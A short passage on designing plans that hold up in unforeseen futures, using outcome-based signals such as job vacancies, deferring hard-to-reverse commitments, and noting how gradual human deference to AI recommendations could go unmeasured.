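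A plan can still work in a future that nobody described if its signals track results instead of causes. A government that expands retraining when vacancies fall will do so whether the cause is AI, a recession or something nobody has thought of. Putting off commitments that would be hard to reverse also helps. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises this problem for AI systems, which might commit to a bargaining strategy without having conceived of how the other side thinks about fairness. A system that commits earlier is more likely to discover afterwards that it left something out.

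Such signals work only if the change affects something people are already measuring. Suppose clerks keep their jobs and their pay, but gradually stop making decisions because they approve whatever an AI system recommends. Vacancies would not fall, so the government would never expand its plan, and retraining would not help much anyway.
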